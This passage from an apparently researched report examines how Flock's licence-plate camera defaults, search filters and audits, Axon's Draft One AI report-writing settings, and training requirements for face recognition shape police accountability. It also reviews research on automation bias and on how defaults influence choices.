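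Canfield turned off all the cameras on 2 February 2026, and the council voted unanimously on 24 February to end the contract. He still called licence plate cameras "an essential tool" and credited them with helping to identify or arrest 41 suspects. He recommended that the city appoint a dedicated auditor before launching any future complex system and check every feature against its policies.

### What the defaults taught

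Flock describes sharing as opt-in and says federal sharing is now off by default, but it's unclear what a new customer's settings looked like in 2024. Flock's list of improvements suggests that the choice was easy to misunderstand, since the company added a warning label to the National Lookup sign-up screen in April 2025 to explain what the feature did. In an email to California police, Flock Safety (2026) conceded that "clearer guidance and stronger safeguards" would have helped customers comply with the law. Mountain View may not have been the only city with this problem. *How to Speak to City Councils About Public Safety Technology*, Flock's handbook for police, describes another California agency that kept its council's support after finding that a configuration problem from its early set-up had accidentally opened its data.

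Flock's advice also treated wide sharing as normal. Colwell (2025), who runs customer experience at Flock, emailed customers in December 2025 to suggest that they consider moving from National to Statewide Lookup. The email, *What you Need to Know About Recent Online Disclosures*, responded to HaveIBeenFlocked, a website that had made police search logs easy to look through. Colwell called the change temporary and said agencies could reopen their settings in early 2026, after Flock released new safeguards. Customers could easily conclude that narrower sharing was mainly a precaution against publicity.

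The ACLU's Massachusetts branch found that Flock's standard agreement lets the company disclose a department's data for "investigative purposes", even if the department allows only its own officers to access it. This clause applies by default, though Boston's police negotiated a change.

### What staff said about search reasons

Flock told customers what officers should write in the reason field. In February 2025, a senior customer success manager told the police chief in Ridgecrest, California, that including a case number or call number was "a Flock Requirement + Best Practice". The software didn't enforce this and accepted almost any entry.

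Eight months earlier, another manager had given Ridgecrest different advice while helping the department set up its transparency portal, which can include a public version of the search log. "There is nothing the public can gain from this report," she wrote, because it shows only the date, camera and reason. If officers weren't consistently using case numbers, she added, "that may be a reason to hide the Search Audit". A colleague sent the same text to Prosser nine months later, so it was probably a standard email.

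These messages appear in van Pelt's *Flock vs. FOIA*. Van Pelt runs HaveIBeenFlocked and campaigns against the company. He interprets the email as an instruction to hide evidence. That reading is a little harsh, since the manager left the choice to the department. Still, she anticipated that officers might ignore a Flock requirement, and instead of offering to train them, she suggested a way to keep the public from noticing.

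The best-known advice on wording search reasons came from a police intelligence centre in the Houston area, not from Flock. In late 2025 the centre, whose members include the FBI and ICE, told officers to be "as vague as permissible" about why they were searching. 404 Media's *Police Told to Be 'as Vague as Permissible'* reports that the centre feared people would use HaveIBeenFlocked to retaliate against officers, but offered no evidence that anyone had.

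Many officers already gave vague reasons for their searches. Houston police mostly entered a meaningless reason or none, according to Government Technology's *Flock CEO Responds to Scrutiny of Houston Police's Surveillance Tech Use*. Flock's spokeswoman said nobody could search without entering something, and the reporters couldn't explain the blanks. Flock's CEO, Garrett Langley, said agencies should set their own policies for how officers fill in the field. In Waukesha, Wisconsin, one officer ran nearly 400 searches with a single full stop as the reason. The department gave the officer extra training after the Wisconsin Examiner asked about the searches.

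Often nobody was reading the logs. When the Washington researchers requested the logs, some records officers didn't seem to know how to get them. The city of Sedro-Woolley replied that it had never run either report. Five other cities refused to release their Network Audits, partly on the grounds that they had never reviewed them.

### The word filter

Flock made its first major fix on 12 June 2025, when it began blocking certain search terms for Illinois data. It later extended the filter to other states with relevant laws, and in November it let any agency turn the filter on. If an officer gives a reason related to immigration enforcement or reproductive care, the search skips every network that has the filter on.

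The filter can stop an officer who is unaware of another state's law, but it does little to stop one who knows the law. According to the ACLU, officers soon realised they could type "investigation" or even "hehehe" as the reason instead. Cleveland turned on the immigration filter in late 2025 and still logged 163 immigration-related searches between 28 December and 27 January, according to Gadget Review's *Cleveland Flock Surveillance Network Used for Immigration Searches Despite Safeguards*. Some of the reasons included "I.C.E.", so the full stops may have got these searches past the filter.

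The filter may also make misuse harder to find. Flock Safety says in *Search Safeguards* (2025) that it doesn't "process, store, or log any prohibited queries". If an officer rephrases a blocked search, an auditor will therefore see only the second version. Before launching the filter, Flock had gone through its logs and cut off 47 agencies from Illinois data because they had agreed to follow Illinois law and then repeatedly entered prohibited reasons. That enforcement depended on entries that the filter now keeps out of the log.

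The filter also covers only two subjects. Flock's standard list of prohibited uses includes searches based solely on a protected class. However, according to the EFF, police in Grand Prairie, Texas, searched six times for a slur for Roma people, using a Flock feature that finds vehicles travelling together.

### Menus, federal users and offence types

In July 2025 Flock let departments require a case number and replace the free-text box with a menu of reasons. The menu prevents officers from entering a full stop or "hehehe" as a reason, and makes the logs easier to sort. But as the ACLU points out, it also shows a dishonest officer which answers are acceptable.

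The changes of August 2025 were more robust because they didn't depend on the reason a user gave for a search. Flock put federal agencies in a separate category, removed them from both lookups and limited them to one-to-one sharing. This closed the route that the Border Patrol may have used in Washington. The changes don't stop a local officer from running a search on behalf of a federal agent. They also don't cover state agencies that enforce immigration law under a federal programme, two of which searched Cleveland's cameras.

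In December 2025 Flock began requiring officers to choose an offence type from the FBI's crime-reporting categories before every search. Thomas (2025), writing for the company in *Policy Pulse*, described this as "a declaration of the specific offense under investigation". But an officer can still choose a false category, such as burglary when tracking an ex-girlfriend.

Along with the requirement, Flock removed officers' names, the plates they searched and their typed reasons from Network Audits, which made such a lie harder for outsiders to catch. A town now sees which agency searched its cameras, when and for what type of offence, so if the Texas search happened today, the word "abortion" wouldn't appear in Prosser's log.

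Flock said it wanted to protect officers and active investigations, and it had some reason for concern. 404 Media's *Police Unmask Millions of Surveillance Targets Because of Flock Redaction Error* describes how released logs exposed people the police were looking for. Flock could have hidden the plates from the public while letting the camera's owner see the search reasons. Instead, the owner now depends on the searching officer's department to check for misuse.

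### Automated log checks

Few departments have the staff to read thousands of log entries. In April 2026 Flock released Audit Assistance, a free tool that looks for searches outside an agency's usual pattern and alerts the agency's administrators. Police Magazine's *Flock Safety Introduces Audit Assistance, Its Latest Trust & Compliance Tool* (2026), based on a company press release, quotes police who are satisfied with the tool. A major in Fairfax County, Virginia, which tested it early, said it made every search accountable.

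There is some evidence that Flock's audit function can detect misuse. In August 2026, police in Savannah, Georgia, fired six employees, four of them officers, over accusations that they had searched for friends and relatives and let an outside officer use the city's cameras. The department said it had learned of the misuse through the audit function.

No independent party has tested the tool, however. The Washington Post found nearly 50 cases of officers charged with or accused of misusing the cameras, often to follow partners or relatives. Flock cites such arrests as proof that its auditing works. The ACLU replies that without knowing how many officers misuse the system, nobody can say whether the tool catches 95% of them or 5%. If the tool compares searches with an agency's usual pattern, it should be better at spotting one officer's odd behaviour than a bad habit the whole department shares.

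### The changes of August 2026

On 13 August 2026 Flock announced that several optional safeguards would become compulsory by 1 January. Rankin and Lauer (2026), in *Flock Safety says it will totally be better*, describe the main changes:

- Every police customer must use the audit tool, which will lock out a user after abnormal searches until the department has reviewed them.
- Officers must enter a code from their department's records system that ties each search to a case. Flock will flag emergency overrides for review.
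- Departments can choose which types of offence outsiders may search their data for.
- Flock will keep data for seven days as standard instead of 30, except for evidence tied to a case.

The case code could be a big improvement if Flock's software checks that the case exists. If it accepts any number, officers can invent one, though an auditor could still look the number up, which is impossible when the reason given is only "investigation". The control over offence types still relies on the searching officer to choose honestly from a menu.

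The shorter retention period limits what an officer can see even if they lie about the reason for a search, usually to a week of someone's movements instead of a month. Flock said about 90% of searches already concern data less than a week old, so police should lose little. The ACLU, which favours 48 hours, said the change may be "a step in the right direction", but dismissed most of the other changes as retreads. It also warned that the exception for evidence could make the limit ineffective if Flock preserves all the data a search covers instead of only the relevant matches. Departments can still keep data for longer where the law allows.

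Robert Frommer, a lawyer at the Institute for Justice, a public interest law firm, called the package "window dressing" because police officers would still decide whom to search for, a decision he thought judges should make. Ian Adams, a criminologist at the University of South Carolina, said anyone with policing experience could have foreseen that officers would run searches for personal reasons, which had also been a problem with older police databases. Chuck Wexler, who heads the Police Executive Research Forum, a think tank, believed communities could balance privacy against crime prevention, but expected department policy to contribute more to that balance than changes by the company. Mountain View already had such a policy, but a setting that its police say they had never heard of overrode it for nearly 17 months.

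## Axon Draft One: settings that decide what can be checked

Draft One, Axon's software for writing police reports, uses a language model to write a first draft, which an officer then edits. Flock's logs at least recorded who ran a search and what reason they gave, but until at least December 2025 Draft One kept no copy of what the model had written. A defence lawyer who found a mistake in the finished report couldn't tell whether the officer or the model had made it.

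Axon announced Draft One in April 2024 and sells it as an add-on to the body cameras and evidence storage that many departments already buy from the company.

### From recording to filed report

Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) sets out the process. Suppose an officer has interviewed someone whose car was stolen:

1. When she stops recording, the system uploads the audio and transcribes it. Five minutes later she can request a draft.
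2. She selects the recording and enters the type of incident, the level of charge and whether she made an arrest.
3. She can speak or type extra details, such as what she saw.
4. The model turns the transcript and her details into a narrative of about 200 to 800 words. Where information is missing, it leaves a bracketed note asking her to insert it.
5. She corrects the draft and deals with the notes. The software rejects the report if any note remains.
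6. She types her name under a statement that she has reviewed the report in detail, that it matches her recollection, and that she is willing to testify to its accuracy. She then submits it to a supervisor or pastes it into another company's records system.

The model uses the words on the recording and ignores the video. An Axon manager told ASIS International, an association of security professionals, that audio gives a more complete account of most incidents because officers often arrive after the crime and spend their time interviewing people. But background noise can end up in the report. Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026) describes a case in Heber City, Utah, where an officer's camera picked up a Disney film playing nearby, which led the AI-written report to state that he had turned into a frog.

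Smaller errors are harder to spot. Police in Arvada, Colorado, staged a stolen car report for Westword's *RoboCop on Patrol*. The software misspelled the caller's name, although she had spelled it out, and turned her vape pen into a "bank pen". The officer caught both mistakes and finished editing within ten minutes, but he had just done the interview and a journalist was watching.

### The settings and their defaults

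Axon bars TASER instructors from changing its slides, but it leaves most of Draft One's safeguards to each department's administrator. The March 2026 guide describes these settings:

| Setting | What it does | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Signed statement | Officer must type her name before submitting | Required, but the department can rewrite the text |
| Blocked incidents | Prevents drafts for chosen offences and charge levels | Blocks felonies and any incident with an arrest |
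| Header or footer | Adds a line disclosing the use of AI | Optional, and officers can delete it |
| Planted errors | Adds absurd sentences that the officer must remove | Optional |
| Minimum edits | Requires or recommends changes to 10, 20, 30 or 40% of the words | Optional |
| Choice of recordings | Limits which recordings an officer can use | Only those assigned to her |
| Original draft | Saves the model's unedited version | Off |

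The software blocks drafts for serious cases based on the officer's answers in the second step. If it blocks a report about a felony, she can label the incident a misdemeanour and try again. The audit log records both attempts, but a supervisor has to read it to catch her.

An officer can also easily meet the minimum for edits without checking anything, because deleting or moving words counts. If the draft is accurate, the officer has to change sentences that were fine.

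The planted errors include a sentence about a spy network of "highly trained squirrels". They force an officer to look at the draft, which a reminder cannot do. But she could find the planted errors by skimming and still miss the bank pen.

The signature requirement also has a gap, because an officer who uses another company's records system can copy up to half the draft, 250 characters at a time, before the software prompts her to sign.

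### What departments chose

The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office in Florida chose some of the strictest settings. It allows Draft One only for incidents without a criminal charge and requires a disclosure at the end of each report, according to EFF. Police in Lake Havasu City, Arizona, and Campbell, California, also require the disclosure.

In Colorado, police in Frederick and Wheat Ridge use the planted errors, while Arvada and Westminster have turned them off. Frederick has, however, turned off the automatic disclosure. Axon's chief executive admitted that most agencies say they wouldn't use the planted errors, according to Criminal Legal News.

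Arvada may also have loosened Axon's default on arrests, which blocks the use of Draft One for them unless the department decides otherwise. To show that the software sometimes favours suspects, Arvada's spokesman told Westword that when a suspect threatens to kill an officer's family during an arrest, Draft One writes that the suspect "was upset". His example suggests that Arvada's officers use the software for arrests.

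Many departments trying the tool did not disclose that they were using AI, according to a Mother Jones investigation described in Marketplace's *Police depts. are quietly disabling AI report safeguards* (2025). As a result, prosecutors and defence lawyers may not know to ask about it.

### The EFF's records requests

In spring 2025 the EFF sent public records requests to dozens of agencies it believed were using Draft One. It asked for Draft One reports, audit logs, screenshots of the settings, contracts, training materials, evaluations of trials, and emails with Axon. It published the results that July.

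Its main finding was that Draft One discarded the model's draft. Once an officer had pasted the text elsewhere and closed the window, nothing showed which words the model had written. At a recorded roundtable, Axon's senior product manager for generative AI told police that the company didn't store the original "by design", because it didn't want to "create more disclosure headaches for our customers". A defence lawyer or a judge might demand to see a stored draft.

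Another Axon employee added that nobody expects an officer using a word processor to save every version. But an officer using a word processor writes every version herself. As EFF points out, Draft One's text comes from both the officer and the software, so an officer caught in a lie could blame the software. An honest officer also can't prove that a false sentence came from the model.

Departments also struggled to identify which reports had involved AI. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, one of Axon's most heavily promoted customers, said they couldn't produce a list. Palm Beach County found more than 3,000 reports from about four months by searching for "Draft One" in the reports' disclosure line.

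When Frederick's police needed a list of Draft One reports for a reporter in August 2024, an Axon representative told them to look through each user's log, because this "wasn't a scenario we anticipated needing to make easy". Axon, which tracked the reports internally, then exported the list itself. An administrator in Frederick wrote to the company, "We love having new toys until the public gets wind of them."

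Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2025) explained how to export a list of every Draft One user on the company's evidence system, though not on its separate records system. The EFF overstated this gap when it reported two months later that a department apparently couldn't export a list of everyone who had used Draft One. By March 2026 a single report covered users of both systems.

### Axon's reply

In a written response to the criticism, Axon said it had built Draft One "to make its use visible at every stage". It cited safeguards that help agencies, officers and the public understand when and how AI has contributed to a report. On a product page, Axon advertises an event history that supports transparency "without storing the draft itself".

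This shows whether an officer used the software, but not who wrote a particular sentence.

In a document dated 26 June 2025, two weeks before the EFF's report came out, Axon (2025) described a data-sharing arrangement in which it would compare drafts with the submitted reports to see what officers had changed. It planned to remove personal information first and use the results to improve the product. The same comparison would have helped a department's supervisors check whether officers were correcting their drafts.

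### What Axon teaches about reviewing drafts

Axon's guide tells officers not to assume that a draft is "complete and accurate," to check names and dates, and to add anything that nobody said aloud. Axon also provides training inside the application and through its online academy.

The guide also advises officers at the scene to describe aloud what they see and decide, repeat what people tell them, and ask more questions, because the model can use only what the microphone picks up. Some of this is good police practice anyway. But an officer who says "he's reaching for something" also gives the model her interpretation, which may then appear in the draft as fact.

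In its sales document *Draft One vs Other Generative AI Solutions for Police Report Writing* (2024), Axon claimed to have turned off "all creativity" so that the software "sticks to the facts". This may reduce embellishment, but it can't correct transcription errors such as "bank pen".

Some of Axon's materials also disagree about how the product works:

- On a marketing page, Axon says officers "must manually fill in these blanks", meaning the bracketed notes. According to the launch announcement in Police Magazine, they can also just remove them.
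- A product page promises English reports from conversations in English and Spanish with no manual translation. In the March 2026 guide, Axon says that the software supports only English and tells officers to translate aloud.
- In the 2024 sales paper, Axon said that video was "always available" for checking a report. Under a permission explained in the 2026 guide, people in a newly created user role can't watch the video unless an administrator allows it, though they can still draft reports from the transcript.

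The last of these could matter most, because if an administrator sets up a new role and overlooks the permission, officers in that role will vouch for reports based on memory and a transcript that may be wrong.

### Does it save time?

Draft One's main selling point is that it saves time. Axon's website still claimed in October 2026 that the software halves report-writing time, according to Daily Press' *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers' reports* (2026). The company has also advertised a testimonial from police in Fort Collins, Colorado, reporting an 82% cut, according to Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?*. Arvada's police reported an efficiency gain of 50 to 60%.

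Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024), in *No Man's Hand*, tested the claim in a randomised trial with 85 participants in the patrol division of a medium-sized police department. The researchers used computer time stamps to compare how long officers with and without access to the software took on each report, from start to filing. They found that AI did not make report writing faster.

Time stamps are a rough measure because they can include interruptions, and the trial covered one department with an early version of the product. The trial is therefore stronger evidence against a 50% saving than against a saving of a minute or two.

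Officers' impressions of how much time a tool saves can differ from measured times. In a survey after a randomised trial at one agency, 48% of the officers who had used an AI report tool said it saved them time, but they rated its effect on speed no higher than officers without it did. A department that asks its officers whether they like the software could easily get very favourable answers.

Anchorage's police dropped Draft One after a three-month trial. According to EFF, the deputy chief said that reviewing the drafts had used up much of the time saved in writing them. Axon's instructions to review drafts carefully therefore conflict with its sales pitch that the software saves time. A department that bought it to save hours has a reason to leave the planted-error and minimum-edit settings turned off.

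In a more recent test, officers in Lafayette spent seven months using Form One, a newer Axon product that fills in names and addresses. One officer said that a form he used to complete in 30 seconds now took three minutes because of the tool's errors, according to emails that Forbes obtained and Techdirt quoted. Axon replied that Lafayette had early access to an unfinished tool. A research summary published by the ACLU of Oregon concludes that no independent evaluation supports what vendors tell police departments.

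There is less evidence on quality. In one experiment, 92 experienced police supervisors assessed 80 reports without knowing which involved AI. They rated the AI reports lower for accuracy but approved them at the same rate. The experiment compared six aspects of quality, so the difference in accuracy could be due to chance. If the difference is real, supervisors' approval is a weak safeguard against errors that officers miss.

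### Whose rules reach the officer?

Draft One uses another company's language model. 404 Media's *Here Is What Axon's Bodycam Report Writing AI Looks Like* identified it in 2024 as OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, and Westword later named GPT-4o. Several sets of rules could therefore apply to a single report: OpenAI's terms for companies that build on its models, the terms of any cloud provider involved, Axon's contract with the department, and the department's own policy.

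A contract normally binds only its parties. If OpenAI banned a use, the ban would bind Axon, but an officer would probably learn of it only if Axon put it in the department's contract or built it into the software, or if the department added it to its own policy. Axon doesn't mention OpenAI or any model supplier's rules in its 2026 guide. It does mention Microsoft's cloud, because the department's IT staff may need to let officers' computers connect to Microsoft's speech service for dictation. The rules an officer sees are Axon's warnings, the settings her department chose, and the statement she signs.

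Enforcement is also harder for a model supplier, which may see only text arriving from Axon's account and not know which officer or department sent it. Cutting off Axon over one department's conduct would cut off every other department using Draft One.

A supplier's general rule can also leave Axon a lot of room for interpretation. Anthropic, for example, bans using its models to suggest decisions in law enforcement. That ban doesn't govern Draft One, which is built on OpenAI's models, but under a similar ban it would be unclear whether Draft One could draft a report, just as it would be unclear whether it could summarise a witness statement. This would be true even if a prosecutor later relied on the report to decide on charges.

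Departments need to read promises about data just as carefully. Axon told customers in 2024 that their data "stays within your walls" and would not train future Axon models. When officers dictate, their speech now goes to Microsoft's servers, so the first promise holds only if "your walls" include at least one of Axon's suppliers. The second promise doesn't cover OpenAI's models. A department that wants the same assurance about those should get it in its contract with Axon, the only one of these companies it deals with directly.

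### Laws that required a record

Two states passed laws in 2025 that took some of these choices away from departments and vendors. Utah's SB 180 requires a disclaimer on any report written wholly or partly by generative AI, and requires officers to certify that they checked the report for accuracy. California's SB 524 also requires disclosure. According to EFF, it bans vendors from selling or sharing the information that police give the AI, and requires departments to keep the first draft.

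Draft One could not meet that last requirement when the EFF published its investigation. Axon had avoided storing drafts to spare its customers disclosure problems. After the investigation, it scheduled a feature for December 2025 that lets agencies save original drafts indefinitely, and said it had added this to support new legislation.

The feature is off by default, which Axon says gives agencies time to update their policies first. It is available only to US law enforcement, although Axon also markets Draft One in Canada. Departments can choose to delete drafts along with the recordings they are based on, but Axon warns against this where reports must be kept longer than the recordings. A California department that did so anyway could break the law by deleting a draft too early.

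Even with a saved draft, a reviewer can't fully separate the officer's words from the model's. Axon keeps the version the officer saw before editing, but that version may already include details she spoke or typed in the third step. The log shows that she added something, but not what she added. Departments can also let officers generate a draft from their narration alone, with no recording to compare it with.

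Axon is also working to reduce the need for edits. Its *Detailed Description of Use Case* describes software that learns a department's preferred style by comparing its drafts with its finished reports. The software keeps only patterns found in more than 60% of the pairs and deletes its temporary copies within six hours. This could spare officers some tedious corrections, but it could also make drafts look more finished, so officers may check them less closely.

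Some prosecutors are stricter than either state. The prosecuting attorney's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, refuses any police narrative written with AI. One of its reasons was that some errors are so small that officers will miss them in review, even though officers must declare under penalty of perjury that the report is accurate.

Stanley (2026), in *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports*, gives another reason to keep the drafts. A company that sells police other equipment has an interest in how that equipment appears in their reports, and could train its AI to leave the equipment out or make it look good. He argues from incentives and doesn't show that Axon has done this, but Axon does make both the Taser and the software that may describe its use. A department could look for such a pattern by comparing saved drafts with the video, but the default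 setting would leave it no drafts to compare.

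## What audits and experiments show about user training

Officers in the six cases were often poorly trained, but the cases can't show how much better they would have behaved with good training. A course could teach a detective that a face recognition match is only a lead. It could also make her better at telling whether two photos show the same person, or more likely to look for other evidence before an arrest, even when her supervisor wants the case closed. A course that does one of these may not do the others, and agencies often record only whether officers attended.

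### Who took the training

GAO's *Facial Recognition Services* (2023) covers seven federal law enforcement agencies that used commercial or non-profit face recognition services between October 2019 and March 2022. All seven began without requiring any training in the technology. The six that could supply search figures reported about 63,000 searches, and staff ran about 60,000 of those while their agency had no training requirement. Some staff may have taken optional courses, so untrained people did not necessarily run all 60,000. The totals are also too low, because the FBI couldn't fully count its searches on two services.

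The FBI recommended a 24-hour course on comparing faces to staff in one unit that used Clearview. Across the bureau, GAO found, only 10 of the 196 people who had accessed Clearview had completed face recognition training. Yet officials had told the FBI's AI Ethics Council that staff in the unit were required to take the training, and the council judged the use of Clearview ethical partly for that reason. This fits what Meyer and Rowan called decoupling, in which an organisation's formal policies differ from what its staff actually do.

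From March 2021, Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), a branch of Immigration and Customs Enforcement, required its staff to take a three-and-a-half-hour course on the limits of facial recognition and the agency's rules. From July, it also required an hour of training on Clearview itself. Over roughly the next year, 15 of the 106 people who used Clearview searched before finishing the required training. They ran 569 searches, or 21% of the total, which was more per person than their trained colleagues. HSI officials said they hadn't known. An administrator was supposed to check each person's certificates before opening an account, so the mistake was probably in that manual step.

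Still, HSI's training requirement worked much better than the FBI's recommendation. About 86% of HSI's users had taken training before searching, while only 5% of the FBI's had taken any at all.

The US Marshals Service made training compulsory in February 2023, using Clearview's four-hour course and a yearly refresher. It also cut the number of staff with active accounts from 103 to three, who now run searches for everyone else. This cut may have done more than the course, since three people are much easier to supervise. At three other agencies, headquarters didn't know about the searches because staff had used free trials, as many local officers did.

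The agencies have since carried out seven of GAO's ten recommendations. The FBI made training mandatory in December 2023, and HSI adopted an annual check of its Clearview users in June 2024. Customs and Border Protection let its two services expire and created a required course for staff who plan to use face recognition. The other three recommendations, about privacy requirements, were still open at their latest updates, two of which were in January 2026.

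The current rules are less clear. In 2025 the Department of Homeland Security's face recognition directive disappeared from its website. The department called this routine maintenance, but didn't tell a federal privacy board whether the directive still applied, according to Biometric Update's *Trump administration expands facial recognition while erasing oversight policy*. By February 2026 ICE had used a newer phone app, Mobile Fortify, 100,000 times in the field, which is more than all the searches GAO counted. The 100,000 figure comes from a WIRED story summarised in Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*.

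GAO checked who had taken a course, but not whether they made fewer mistakes afterwards.

### Arrests that broke the rule

Many police departments have a written rule that a face recognition match is only a lead. *Arrested by AI* (The Washington Post, 2025) examined how well officers followed it. Of the 75 departments identified as using the technology, 40 shared records of cases that had led to arrests. Records from 17 of the 40 lacked enough detail to show whether officers had looked for other evidence. Of the remaining 23 departments, 15 had arrested people without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime, in most cases against the department's own policy.

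One such arrest was enough to put a department among the 15, so the figures don't show how often officers break the rule, only that having the rule doesn't always stop them.

Months after two men beat a security guard on a St. Louis train platform, detective Matthew Shute searched for one of them by running a blurry picture of a man in a hood and a surgical mask through facial recognition software. The software's manual required high-quality pictures, and the city's policy was that results "should not be used as the sole basis for any decision". The software returned several candidates, and Shute pursued one of them, Christopher Gatlin.

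Police then showed photos to the guard, who had a brain injury and remembered almost nothing. He first pointed to a different man and chose Gatlin only after another detective prompted him. Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because he had cut off an ankle monitor while on release. A judge threw out the identification, and prosecutors dropped the charges. In court, Shute agreed that this wasn't a reliable way to identify a suspect.

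The St. Louis County police say they train officers to find independent evidence, but an officer could think a witness's identification of the suspect counts. Gary Wells, a psychologist who studies eyewitnesses, told The Washington Post that facial recognition software may pick someone who looks so much like the culprit that a witness will naturally choose him too. A course that tells officers to "corroborate" a match therefore needs to explain that a witness's identification isn't really independent of the match.

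Other wrongful arrests had different causes. A trained examiner for the state of Michigan compared facial features in detail and wrongly picked out Robert Williams, whom Detroit police then arrested. That was at least partly a failure of skill. In Miami, the software correctly identified Jason Vernau in a bank's video, but he had cashed a legitimate cheque there on the same day as a fraud. Police didn't check the time of his transaction, a mistake that being better at comparing faces wouldn't have prevented.

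The Post counted eight wrongful arrests in the United States, and ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests* later listed at least 14. More cases surfaced in 2026. *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) describes Florida officers who treated the software's candidate matches as sufficient grounds for arrest. *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (McConvey, 2026) reports that a Tennessee woman who spent six months in jail is suing over a false match by police in North Dakota.

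Courts may give officers a stronger reason to follow the rule. The Post had found four arrests made without corroboration in Florence, Kentucky, where the local prosecutor defended letting officers use "common sense". In November 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss a lawsuit against a Florence detective over another man's arrest for cheque fraud, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The judge wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on an uncorroborated conclusion by AI. The detective denies wrongdoing. He doesn't have automatic immunity at this stage and may have to pay damages. According to the complaint, his department already had a policy of treating a match as only a lead.

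### Can a course teach people to compare faces?

Face recognition software usually leaves the final comparison to a person, and people are bad at it. In one study, passport officers looked for a target among faces that software had selected, a task that was part of their daily work. They got more than half of their decisions wrong and did no better than untrained people.

Towler, Kemp and colleagues (2019), in *Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?*, reviewed eleven professional courses and tested four. Before and after each course, trainees judged whether pairs of photos showed the same person. Control groups took the same tests but received other training, mostly on unrelated subjects such as workplace safety.

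| Course | Trainees | Control group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two online courses, one hour each | 60 students | 30 students | No gain on any of three tests |
| Half-day class | 204 staff at an Australian agency | 42 online workers | No gain on any of three tests |
| Three-day class | 32 UK police officers and staff | 20 students | Gains on two matching tests, but not on police casework |

The short courses had almost no effect. Training accounted for at most about 2% of the relevant variation in scores, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The three-day class accounted for 9% on a test with clear studio photos taken on the same day, and trainees reached 93% accuracy. But on the test that most resembled their work, which paired a good photo with a poor one, they scored 72% after training, compared with 71% for the control group and 50% for guessing.

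The three-day class had few trainees, so the casework test could have missed a small benefit. The control groups for the half-day and three-day classes also differed from the trainees in age and occupation, though this matters less because the researchers compared everyone's scores from before and after the classes.

Trainees couldn't tell that the half-day class hadn't worked. Right after the class, 93% believed they had improved, compared with 31% of the control group. An agency therefore can't rely on trainees' opinions to judge whether a course works. The false confidence could also do harm if it makes an officer more confident in a wrong match. Fewer than half of the eleven courses told trainees that comparing unfamiliar faces is difficult.

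These results make the FBI's new training requirement less reassuring. The training must follow guidelines from an international working group on face identification. Towler and colleagues point out that those guidelines cite no research showing that the recommended training works, and that the short courses they tested complied with them. The FBI's own 24-hour course is longer than most, but it wasn't one of the four courses tested.

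Improving a course may not require making it longer. *Masked face identification is improved by diagnostic feature training* tested just 14 slides that told people to compare ears and facial marks such as moles. People who read them got better at matching masked faces. A control group read slides about resolving conflicts instead.

Specialist examiners also tend to outperform ordinary people, perhaps because of mentoring and practice, or because they were talented to begin with. Towler and colleagues suggest that agencies recruit people who are naturally good at the task, or combine several people's judgements. The Marshals Service could easily do this when choosing its three searchers.

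### Warnings and bad advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

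The radiologists used a simulated product in an experiment, so these figures don't predict how often hospitals make such mistakes. Experience helped, but even the experts misread more than half of the images when the suggestion was wrong.

Training in AI doesn't remove the problem either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. The researchers randomly assigned some physicians to receive suggestions with serious, deliberate errors. About 70% of each group consulted the suggestions, and physicians given the flawed ones scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. Since every participant had taken the course, the trial can't show whether physicians without it would have done worse.

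Some evidence favours training. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites studies suggesting that doctors may gain more from language models when they also receive AI-literacy training. Both findings could be true if training helps people use good advice but doesn't teach them to spot bad advice.

A warning is cheaper to provide than a course, and most chatbots already have one. Kiyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested this familiar disclaimer in a randomised trial and found it ineffective. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of research on reliance, describes an experiment that gave people a fuller lesson about AI as a source of information. The lesson made them trust AI less in general but didn't reduce the influence of false AI-generated information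 on their reasoning.

Changes to the answer itself have had more mixed results. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers from a model. Sources made people rely more on correct answers and less on incorrect ones. A vendor that shows sources by default would also reach users who skipped the training.

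But researchers can easily mistake greater trust for better judgement. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people received advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. The researchers measured how often people followed good advice or rejected bad advice, so someone who followed every recommendation would have scored 75%. People scored 61.8% when they saw only a general recommendation, and 66.9% when they also saw explanations and separate advice for each type of input. They had become more willing to follow the AI, but no better at noticing its mistakes.

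A more promising approach is to make people think before they accept the AI's answer, for example by asking them to give their own first. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* cites research showing that such "cognitive forcing functions" can reduce over-reliance. The planted errors in Draft One are a crude version of this approach.

### How strongly defaults steer choices

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (2019), by Jachimowicz and colleagues, is the best-known meta-analysis of defaults. It pooled 58 studies with 73,675 participants and found an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations. As a rough illustration, if half of people choose an option when they have to opt in, about three-quarters would have it when they have to opt out.

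The effect of defaults varied a lot. Several studies found no significant effect, and two found that people moved away from the default. Defaults had more influence when people saw them as a recommendation or as the status quo. A police administrator setting up unfamiliar software seems likely to see them both ways, although the studies mostly concerned people's own choices as consumers or on matters such as the environment.

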